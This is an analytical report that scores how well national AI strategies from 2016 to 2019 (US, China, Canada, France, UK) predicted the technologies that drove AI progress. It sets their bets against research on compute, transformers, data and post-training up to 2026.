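# How accurately late-2010s government AI strategies predicted which technologies would drive progress

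## What did governments predict about AI technology, and how can it be scored?

A national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy is a government's plan for promoting and steering AI, meaning computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as recognising speech or translating a text. Governments published the first plans in quick succession. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, counted 18 by November 2018 and found no two with the same set of priorities. The plans cover research funding, training, ethics, public services and other topics. They also contain claims, sometimes only a sentence in an introduction, about what makes AI systems better: faster computers, more data, better methods and, in some cases, quantum computers or chips modelled on the brain. Many of those claims can now be checked against events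 up to December 2026.

In this report, an enabling technology is one that people expect to make AI systems more capable, as opposed to a use of AI such as medical diagnosis. A bet is a statement, funding priority or research target in a government document that implies a technology will advance AI. A driver is an input without which the measured gains of leading AI models would have been much smaller. A government predicted well if its bets were on drivers.

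### The documents

Two American reports came first, in October 2016, both from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates federal research. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed the field and its policy questions. Its companion, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federal research money. The council's June 2019 update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), keeps the 2016 wording of the original seven strategies and puts new material in shaded boxes above it. Its passages on chips and human-level AI are therefore 2016 forecasts that officials chose to repeat, and scoring the two editions separately would count them twice.

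China's State Council released its plan in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030; DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the English text. The industry ministry followed in December with a three-year action plan that is unusual for its numerical targets, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Before either plan, Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had announced $125 million for a strategy that CIFAR would run. The four goals in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* concern researchers, centres of excellence, thought leadership and a national research community, not computers or data. The strategy bet on particular techniques through its choice of cities, which CIFAR described as Canada's main centres for deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and reinforcement learning (learning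 by trial and reward). OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, an entry in a database of national policies, also records that the budget aimed to train more postgraduates in AI and deep learning.

France published *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues) alongside its national strategy in March 2018. The report came from a mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. AI for Humanity's web edition is titled *For a Meaningful AI*. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, and its chairman confirmed the date in a later debate (Hansard, 2022). As a parliamentary committee's report, it did not bind the British government.

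Dutton also tracked Germany, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, sorting their plans by policy area and funding. Half of the 18 strategies in the survey had funding when governments announced them, and the other half were guiding documents that set objectives for later policy. American congressional hearings held between 2016 and 2019 are a different kind of record, because a forecast made there is the witness's own and becomes a government prediction only if a committee or an agency adopts it.

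| Document | Date | Author | Technologies or priorities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (US) | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Big data, machine learning algorithms, more powerful computers |
| Research and development plan (US) | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Statistical methods, data, processing power, graphics chips, brain-inspired chips |
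| Pan-Canadian strategy | March 2017 | Government of Canada, run by CIFAR | Research talent, deep learning, reinforcement learning |
| Japanese strategy | 2017 | Government of Japan | Guiding document, unfunded at launch (Dutton) |
| New Generation plan (China) | July 2017 | State Council, translated by DigiChina | Big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, brain science; brain-inspired and quantum computing as long-range research |
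| Three-year action plan (China) | December 2017 | Industry ministry, translated by DigiChina | Big data, algorithms, computing power, networks, neural network chips |
| Villani report (France) | March 2018 | Villani and colleagues | Algorithms, computing power, data; brain-inspired chips as an example |
| *AI in the UK* | April 2018 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Data, processing power, deep learning |
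| South Korean strategy | 2018 | Government of South Korea | Five research centres, six graduate programmes (Dutton) |
| German and Indian strategies | 2018 | National governments | Goals in all eight policy areas in the survey (Dutton) |
| European Union plan | Due by end of 2018 | European Union | Funded plan in preparation (Dutton) |
| Research plan update (US) | June 2019 | National Science and Technology Council | Computing power, large datasets, advances in machine learning |
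| Congressional hearings (US) | 2016–2019 | House and Senate committees | Vary by witness |

### How a neural network learns

The strategies appeared during a boom in neural networks, and their predictions are hard to judge without knowing how these networks work. A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to later units. The National Science and Technology Council explained in 2016 that in a network for recognising images, the first layer of units finds simple patterns in the image, the second finds patterns among those patterns, and so on, sometimes through more than 100 layers. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters. The council compared them to knobs on a box and noted that a trained model often had hundreds of millions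 of them.

Training is the business of setting the knobs. A practitioner divides a collection of examples into a training set and a test set, and chooses a measure of how good the model's answers are. Engineers usually work with a measure of error, called the loss. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

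new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0.5, and predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network predicts 1, and the squared error is 4. The slope of that error is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.3. The prediction becomes 2.6 and the squared error drops to 0.16. A real training run adjusts all the weights together in this way, over an enormous number of examples. The practitioner then tries the model on the test set, because a model can do well on the examples it was trained on just by fitting their quirks.

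Training a network takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. The total grows roughly with the size of the network multiplied by the number of examples, because a bigger network needs more arithmetic for each example. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they have hundreds of cores that run side by side. Data supplies the examples, which contain the patterns a model can learn. The image systems that the National Science and Technology Council described in 2016 needed people to label thousands of pictures by hand. Today's language models train mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, and the text itself provides the answer. Algorithms are the design of the network and the rules for adjusting it, and better ones reach the same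 performance with less compute.

None of the three does much alone. According to the council's research plan, the neural networks of the 1960s could solve only very simple problems, and they became practical for hard ones after computers began to run many calculations in parallel and researchers adapted their algorithms to the new machines. Because this makes it difficult to divide the credit for progress, an input counts as a driver if gains would have been much smaller without it, and the definition does not require a percentage for each.

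### Diagnoses, forecasts, priorities and hedges

Government documents mention technologies for different reasons, and a fair score depends on telling these apart.

Governments' diagnoses, or explanations of past progress, were very similar in this period. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council credited 25 years of advances largely to statistical methods, large amounts of data and increased processing power. The Villani report, in AI for Humanity's edition, lists complex algorithms, increased computing power and the exponential growth of data. The Lords report cited available data, processing power and improved techniques such as deep learning, according to *AI in the UK*, a summary by the law firm CMS. China's State Council gave a broader list in July 2017, which included the mobile internet, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science as well as big data. Five months later,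 the Chinese industry ministry gave a narrower one, which DigiChina translates as big data, algorithms, computing power and network facilities.

Such a diagnosis counts as a prediction only if it also claims that the causes of past progress will continue to work, and the officials who wrote these passages seldom said so explicitly. The four diagnoses probably match because officials in every capital were listening to the same community of researchers, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent successes.

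The National Science and Technology Council explicitly forecast that the private sector "will be the main engine of progress on AI" and that hardware designed for AI would outperform GPUs. It presented some other expectations as planning assumptions, including that industry would keep increasing its investment. China's action plan, according to DigiChina's text, set a target of having data-centre chips for neural networks by 2020 that could perform 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and more than a trillion per watt. A target like that differs from a forecast because a ministry sets it partly to bring the result about. Meeting it would prove that Chinese firms could make the chip, but not that such chips advance AI. Choosing the target still implies a belief that they would, so it counts as a bet.

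Funding priorities are harder to interpret. The American plan of 2016 concentrated on research that the National Science and Technology Council thought "industry is unlikely to address", so a technology could be missing because the council thought it unimportant or because it trusted companies to fund it. The council also said that the order of its seven strategies did not rank their importance. Some priorities are much easier to score because they come with a reason. In AI for Humanity's edition of its report, the Villani mission wanted new French research institutes to have computing resources to rival those of leading private firms. It argued that the speed and performance of training depend on the scale of the hardware, mainly GPUs, so its funding request includes a claim about what produces better AI.

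Governments sometimes raised a technology as a possibility without saying it was likely to work. In DigiChina's translation, China's State Council called for early work on advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, fields that "may trigger" a fundamental change in AI. In AI for Humanity's edition, the Villani mission suggested a prize challenge for new European chip architectures and mentioned neuromorphic designs, whose circuits imitate features of the brain, "for example".

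### Why funding quantum research is not a prediction

Quantum computers, which calculate with the states of very small physical systems, most clearly show the difference between backing a technology and expecting it to succeed. China's plan lists "quantum intelligent computing" last among eight areas of basic theory and calls for research on quantum-accelerated machine learning, quantum models and quantum AI processors. The State Council separated this research from theoretical work with "clear applied objectives".

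A government can rationally pay for research that it expects to fail. For example, if a programme costs 1 unit and has a 5 per cent chance of returning 50 units, its expected return is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units, more than twice its cost. A government that goes by expected returns should fund the programme despite being 95 per cent sure that it will fail. Readers therefore can't infer the odds of success from the size of a grant unless they also know the size of the hoped-for return, and strategies rarely give a figure for either the odds or the return.

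Governments have other motives for funding research. The National Science and Technology Council made the standard economic case for public money in basic research, which is that a firm bears the whole cost of the work but captures only part of the benefit. It cited studies suggesting that research spending was between a quarter and a half of the best level. This argument applies to doubtful fields as well as promising ones. A state may also want quantum computers for chemistry or codebreaking, whether or not they help AI.

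A single failed long shot does not count against a government, but in principle its whole portfolio could be scored. Even then, a complete lack of successes would be weak evidence of bad judgement. If a government backs 20 unrelated projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, it should expect one to succeed, but there is about a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) that all of them will fail. A quantum programme becomes a scorable prediction when its sponsors also say that the technology will improve AI, give a date, or explain why they prefer it to the alternatives.

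### The scoring rubric

Each prediction can be scored by asking whether the document named the technology, whether it ranked the technology against others, whether it gave a date, and whether the technology had turned out to drive progress by December 2026.

Ranking matters because a long list of technologies will include some that drive progress, whatever its writers understood. China's 2017 plan lists eight areas of basic theory and eight key technologies, with several topics under each. Its one partial ranking concerns the key technologies, for which the State Council wanted to "make algorithms the core; data and hardware the foundation", in DigiChina's translation. Even this leaves room for argument, because a foundation may be as indispensable as a core. The Villani mission favoured data, which it called "the raw material of AI" in AI for Humanity's edition, and put access to data first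 in its three-part strategy.

Dates matter for a plainer reason: without one, an enthusiast can always ask for more time.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Hit | The authors named the technology, it proved a driver, and events bore out the rank or date they gave it |
| Partial hit | The authors named the technology and it proved a driver, but they gave no rank or date, or got one wrong |
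| Miss | The authors expected the technology to drive AI by a time now past and it did not, or they set out to list the causes of progress and omitted a driver |
| Undecided | The period has not run out, or an undated hedge or long-term research priority has not paid off so far |

Scoring the predictions still takes some judgement. December 2026 is a reasonable deadline for undated statements about the near future, which have had at least seven years to come true. Predictions about long-term research should get more time, since the National Science and Technology Council itself expected payoffs in "5 years, 10 years or more". An omission counts as a miss only in a passage that claims to explain progress. It would be unfair to mark down a federal research plan for leaving out something the government expected companies to supply.

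### A partial hit: the "three factors" of 2016

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council attributed the wave of progress that began around 2010 to "three factors that built upon each other". Big data, from sources such as online commerce, social media, science and government, provided the raw material for much better machine learning methods, which in turn relied on more powerful computers. To show the pace of progress, the council cited a well-known image recognition contest in which the best system's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 per cent.

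The passage described the past correctly, and all three factors also drove progress in the following decade, so it scores well on naming. It does not rank the factors, because the council described a chain in which each link needs the others, and it gives no dates for future developments. It is therefore a partial hit.

Because the passage did not rank the three factors, an official with an extra million dollars to spend in 2016 could not have learned from it whether to buy computers, release datasets or fund research into methods. The council's recommendations included open training data and long-term basic research. Both were consistent with the three factors, but a large public computing programme would have been too. The prediction was also not difficult, since many governments arrived at the same list.

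### A forecast still open: "very unlikely" in 20 years

The covering letter to the same report, dated 12 October 2016, makes a bolder prediction, that machines are "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans within 20 years. Because this prediction has a deadline, October 2036, and something close to a probability, it can be graded more finely than the four verdicts allow.

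The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 every time. That is a useful benchmark here, because the council cited a review of half a century of technology forecasts which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

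The scorer has to convert "very unlikely" into a probability. At 10 per cent, the council would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if human-level general AI has not arrived by October 2036, and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it has. The choice of probability matters most if the forecast fails, when 5 per cent would score about 0.90 and 20 per cent would score 0.64. The body of the report contains a firmer forecast, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Treated as a probability near zero, this forecast would score close to 1 if wrong.

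Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Stating 10 per cent gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Rounding down to zero, to sound more certain, gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, which is worse. Any other departure from the true belief also worsens the expected score.

The verdict is still undecided, with about half the period gone. Even a final score of 0.81 would not by itself show that the council judged poorly, since events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. Brier scores become informative when averaged over many forecasts, and the strategies of 2016 to 2019 contain very few statements with both a date and a usable probability, so most of their bets can be given only the coarser verdicts.

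## What drove AI progress between 2016 and 2026?

In 2016, a developer who wanted to translate text, label photographs and answer questions would normally have built three separate systems. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, each trained once and able to perform many different tasks. Compute, data and algorithms all contributed to that change, much as the strategies' diagnoses implied. But "better algorithms" could refer to many different methods, so scoring the strategies fairly requires knowing which methods mattered, how fast each input grew and how much each contributed.

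### What each advance added

Before 2017, the standard neural network for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Details from early in a passage tend to fade from that summary. Each step also depends on the one before it, so an LSTM can't make full use of a GPU's parallel cores.

The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, replaced the running summary with attention. The network turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. For every word, it then scores how relevant each earlier word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the lists. When a trained transformer processes "it" in the sentence "the glass fell off the table and it broke", it might give "glass" a weight of 0.7, "table" 0.2 and everything else 0.1, so its internal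 record of "it" would mostly describe the glass. During training, the network can do these calculations for a whole passage at once, which suits GPUs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that most leading general-purpose models use this design, and that it also improved image and speech recognition.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, or token, and training makes the real continuation more likely. Because this needs no human labels, developers can use trillions of examples. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, which is why the resulting model is useful for so many tasks. Researchers also found that the loss falls in a predictable way:

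loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses constants from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens reaches a loss of about 2.58. Making both ten times larger takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to about 2.13. A company could therefore estimate these diminishing returns before spending money on training.

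After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers shape the model's behavior through further training, called post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Post-training mainly makes the model more useful, and measures of pretraining efficiency don't include that gain.

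Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses automatic checks instead of human opinion to judge a model's answers. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code many times, a computer tests the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts almost never earns a reward to learn from. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

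Models that have had this training write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them break a problem into parts and compare possible answers. Bengio and colleagues report that such models reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the first reasoning models improved on some science and maths tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Unlike training, the intermediate steps use extra compute, and so cost money, every time someone asks a question.

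### How fast the inputs grew

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures up to November 2026. The rate for datasets comes from Bengio and colleagues, and the rate for running AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Input | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× a year | Since 2020 |
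| Cost of training | 3.5× a year | Recent years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5× a year | Recent years |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× in a year | Latest figure, November 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4 to 6). That growth has multiplied it by about 10,000. The trend predates language models, and Epoch AI finds that training compute across AI models generally has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010.

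Training compute doubles about 2.3 times a year, while chip performance per dollar doubles about 0.6 times, so cheaper computation accounts for roughly a quarter of the doublings and higher spending for the rest. The figures cover different periods but are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives about 5.2 times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the largest source of growth since 2018 has probably been the use of more chips in each training cluster, ahead of longer training and better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

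### Three attempts to divide the credit

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 50, the gain is 2. Independent gains multiply, so two improvements of this size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.

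Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the overall rate of algorithmic progress using the size, training data, date and scores on standard text datasets of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the loss formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year. The formula treats a 2020 model as having more parameters than a 2015 model of the same size, and the fit determines how many more. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

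Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Compute grew about ten million-fold in roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, compute therefore accounted for about 60 per cent of the combined growth and better methods for about 40 per cent. Ho and colleagues, who studied only pretraining, likewise concluded that compute had contributed more.

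To find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, removing one component from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the components they tested on small transformers, such as the method for encoding word order and the rule for updating weights, reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements achieved a gain of only 7.9 because the benefits partly overlap.

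They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's lead widens with scale. In their fits, the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093 for a modern transformer and C^−0.067 for an LSTM, where C is compute. When a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match the improvement, so the transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4.

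A second change, which researchers call the Chinchilla rebalancing, also brought larger gains at larger scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger and the dataset only 3.5 times larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should instead grow about tenfold.

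Extrapolating to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7 from the rebalancing and 2.6 from everything else they counted. The total is about 3,360. The share that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is

352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300

log(1,300) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 3.11 ÷ 3.53 ≈ 88 per cent

The transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent.

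This result depends on extrapolating the curves over about five orders of magnitude, because the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still made up most of the gain in these tests, so the finding that a couple of inventions dominated is much more secure than the figure of 3,360.

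*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers a later period, from October 2022 to March 2025. It analyses 809 models with known or estimated training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses a regression to divide the differences in score among training compute, progress shared by all developers, advantages particular to one company, and a remainder specific to each model. Among the best models, it attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences to compute.

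In their comparison of two top models, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with about 5,000 times the compute, scored 84.6 per cent. That is an improvement of 2.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). The regression gives a gain of 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. A 5,000-fold increase is 3.7 such steps, so the predicted effect of compute is 0.79 × 3.7, or 2.9, which is more than the whole improvement. Shared progress and company advantages added another 1.0. Model-specific differences subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

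The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, about eight times larger than the biggest training run known to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as that run, the effect of compute would fall to about 2.2, still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the doubtful estimates, and compute remained the main cause.

Compute matters much less outside the best models, and it explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Among the main developers, the smallest model able to reach a modest score needed 50 times less compute by the end. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, but new abilities mostly required more compute.

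### Why compute and algorithms cannot be cleanly separated

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains in efficiency to the transformer, while Mertens and colleagues attribute most recent progress to compute. These results are compatible because leading developers already used transformers by late 2022, so the switch from LSTMs could not explain differences between the models that Mertens and colleagues studied.

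Suppose that an LSTM needs 8 times as much compute to match a transformer trained on a small compute budget, and 350 times as much to match one trained on a budget a million times larger. These numbers are rounded from Gundlach and colleagues' figures. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each combination of architecture and budget, counting the small budget as 1.

| | Small budget | Budget a million times larger |
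|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1 million |
| Transformer | 8 | 350 million |

Developers who switched to the transformer first and then scaled up compute would credit the transformer with a factor of 8 and compute with a factor of about 44 million. Developers who scaled up first would credit compute with a factor of 1 million and the transformer with a factor of 350. Both accounts are correct, and in each the two factors multiply to about 350 million. The accounts differ by a factor of about 44, which comes from combining the transformer with the added compute, and no experiment can assign it to one or the other.

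This affects the measured pace of progress too. A 2026 online essay on large language models (LLMs), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes a hypothetical world in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018, then invent nothing else until 2025 but keep adding compute. Ho and colleagues' method would show algorithmic progress in every one of those years. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

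Compute also helps researchers find good methods. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers tested in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem. Its value became clear only when models grew. The article also reports that three improvements that work at any scale produced a combined gain of about 3.5 on a small model, compared with 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale.

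### Better algorithms or better data?

"Algorithmic progress" in these studies often means the progress that compute doesn't explain, which includes gains from better training data. Beren Millidge argues that data makes up most of this remainder. Larger datasets also raise the compute figures in these studies. Mertens and colleagues, for example, calculate compute from the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so only the quality of the data ends up in the remainder.

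Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the argument directly by training different combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The earliest dataset held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest was far larger, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. At the largest amount of compute, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer model designs a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the improvement came from data.

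Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their figure for model designs leaves out the largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so they could not measure gains from better data. Together, the two experiments suggest that the transformer was the most important improvement in pretraining up to 2018, and that better data has contributed more than new designs since then.

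Patel and Han give two good reasons not to take this further. They point out that careful filtering probably helps small models most, because large ones have room to absorb poor material. They also think the main achievement of recent model design was to make very large training runs possible by preventing crashes and memory shortages, a benefit that comparisons at equal compute don't measure.

Several moderate gains can multiply into a large one, as the falling cost of training a model like GPT-2 illustrates. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), tuning for particular hardware (2.5×) and better data (8×). This split is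 guesswork by a writer who claims no expertise in training models.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Published estimates of software progress, which includes both algorithms and data, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to a review in Epoch AI's newsletter. The reviewer, who worked on several of the estimates, guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 tests on a single scale and estimates about 6-fold a year, but its results for different model families range from 1-fold to 50-fold.

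The estimates vary partly because companies rarely publish their training compute and partly because the statistical models rely on doubtful assumptions. Ho and colleagues' 2024 method, for instance, assumes that all developers have equally good software on a given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result badly, and the newsletter's author accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

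The largest gap in the evidence is on post-training. There is hardly any public data on how much compute companies use for it, and all three attempts to estimate how much each factor contributed to progress leave most of it out. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models from their main analysis. When they included them, compute explained less of the progress among the most capable models, though still more than any other factor.

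Indirect evidence suggests that post-training now matters a great deal. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, from an industry newsletter, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training alone, on the grounds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model. However, Ho, Denain and colleagues date a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, a few months before reasoning models arrived, and their method finds accelerations in 38 per cent of simulations that contain none.

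### A ranked answer key

The ranking below covers the whole decade.

| Rank | Input | Was it a driver? | Main doubt about its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute, mostly from higher spending | Yes, almost certainly | Part of its effect depended on the transformer |
| 2 | The transformer and large-scale pretraining | Yes, almost certainly | The size of the gain rests on extrapolation from small models |
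| 3 | More and better data | Yes, almost certainly | Might rank second, since studies count data partly as compute and partly as algorithms |
| 4 | Post-training and extra compute at the time of use | Yes, especially since 2024 | Might rank first for the last two years, but nobody has measured it well |
| 5 | Smaller refinements to model design | Borderline | Less than a tenfold gain in total, but some made very large training runs possible |

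Compute comes first because it grew the most and because it made the transformer and reinforcement learning more valuable. The order of the first three is a judgement, and another reader of the same studies could reasonably put the transformer first. A government should therefore not be marked down for ranking algorithms above hardware, as China's State Council did in 2017, or for ranking data above both, as the Villani mission did. Leaving out one of the three is a more serious mistake. So is naming "algorithms" without indicating which kind, because most of the gain came from a few methods that worked well at scale rather than from the many small refinements.

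## Did governments foresee how much computing power would matter?

Computing power was the most important driver of AI progress over the past decade, and almost every government strategy mentioned it. Those mentions are weak evidence of foresight, because computing power was already part of the usual explanation of AI progress. Between 2016 and 2019, no government planned for compute as the input whose shortage would most hold a country back in AI, although France came close. The boldest forecast came from a company executive testifying to Congress, who correctly predicted the direction of change but greatly overestimated its rate.

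### What the strategies planned

American officials understood why hardware mattered. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* tied the revival of deep learning directly to progress in GPUs, including their memory, parallelism and energy efficiency. But this passage is the eighth of nine research topics under the first of seven strategies, and computing has no strategy of its own, unlike shared datasets, technical standards and the workforce. Another topic, "Developing scalable AI systems", concerns coordinating teams of AI systems and people, not larger training runs. Where the council discussed supercomputers, it mainly wanted to use AI to improve them, for instance by predicting workloads and moving less data between processors and memory.

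One reason the government's AI plan contained little about computing is that Washington planned its supercomputers separately. The main programme was the National Strategic Computing Initiative, which the National Science and Technology Council listed in its other 2016 report among efforts that contribute "indirectly" to AI research. NITRD, the federal body that coordinates computing research, revised the programme in November 2019. The *National Strategic Computing Initiative Update* (2019) is not mainly about AI, and responds to more varied hardware, more complex software and new data-intensive applications.

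The council had a chance to change this in 2018, when it asked the public whether the seven strategies needed revision. No respondents wanted to remove one, and many asked for closer work with industry. In response, the National Science and Technology Council's *2019 Update to the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) added an eighth strategy, on public-private partnerships. It also cited a presidential order to improve researchers' access to "high-quality cyberinfrastructure and data", and described new funding for energy-efficient machine learning chips. The council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, but still none on computing.

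China's 2017 plan calls for "AI supercomputing centers", in DigiChina's translation, but doesn't say how many there should be, how powerful they should be or when they should open. Those details would have made it a notable early commitment. The phrase appears in a list of research platforms, next to online education and security at nuclear power stations, although the accompanying text does ask for new computing clusters to support large-scale training. The State Council was more perceptive about high-end chips, which it named among the areas where China lagged behind developed countries. Since October 2022, American export controls have made that gap a serious constraint on Chinese developers. However, skilled people were the input that the State Council called "of the utmost importance".

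France made the strongest bet on compute. The Villani mission wanted public institutes to have machines that could rival those of leading companies, and it proposed a supercomputer for AI research. The French state installed one, called Jean Zay, near Paris in 2019. Three years later an international group of researchers used it to train BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. The usual formula gives the compute:

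6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

That is slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Google's largest language model of 2022 used about six times as much. The French investment did bring a public machine close to what the leading companies had, but about two years later.

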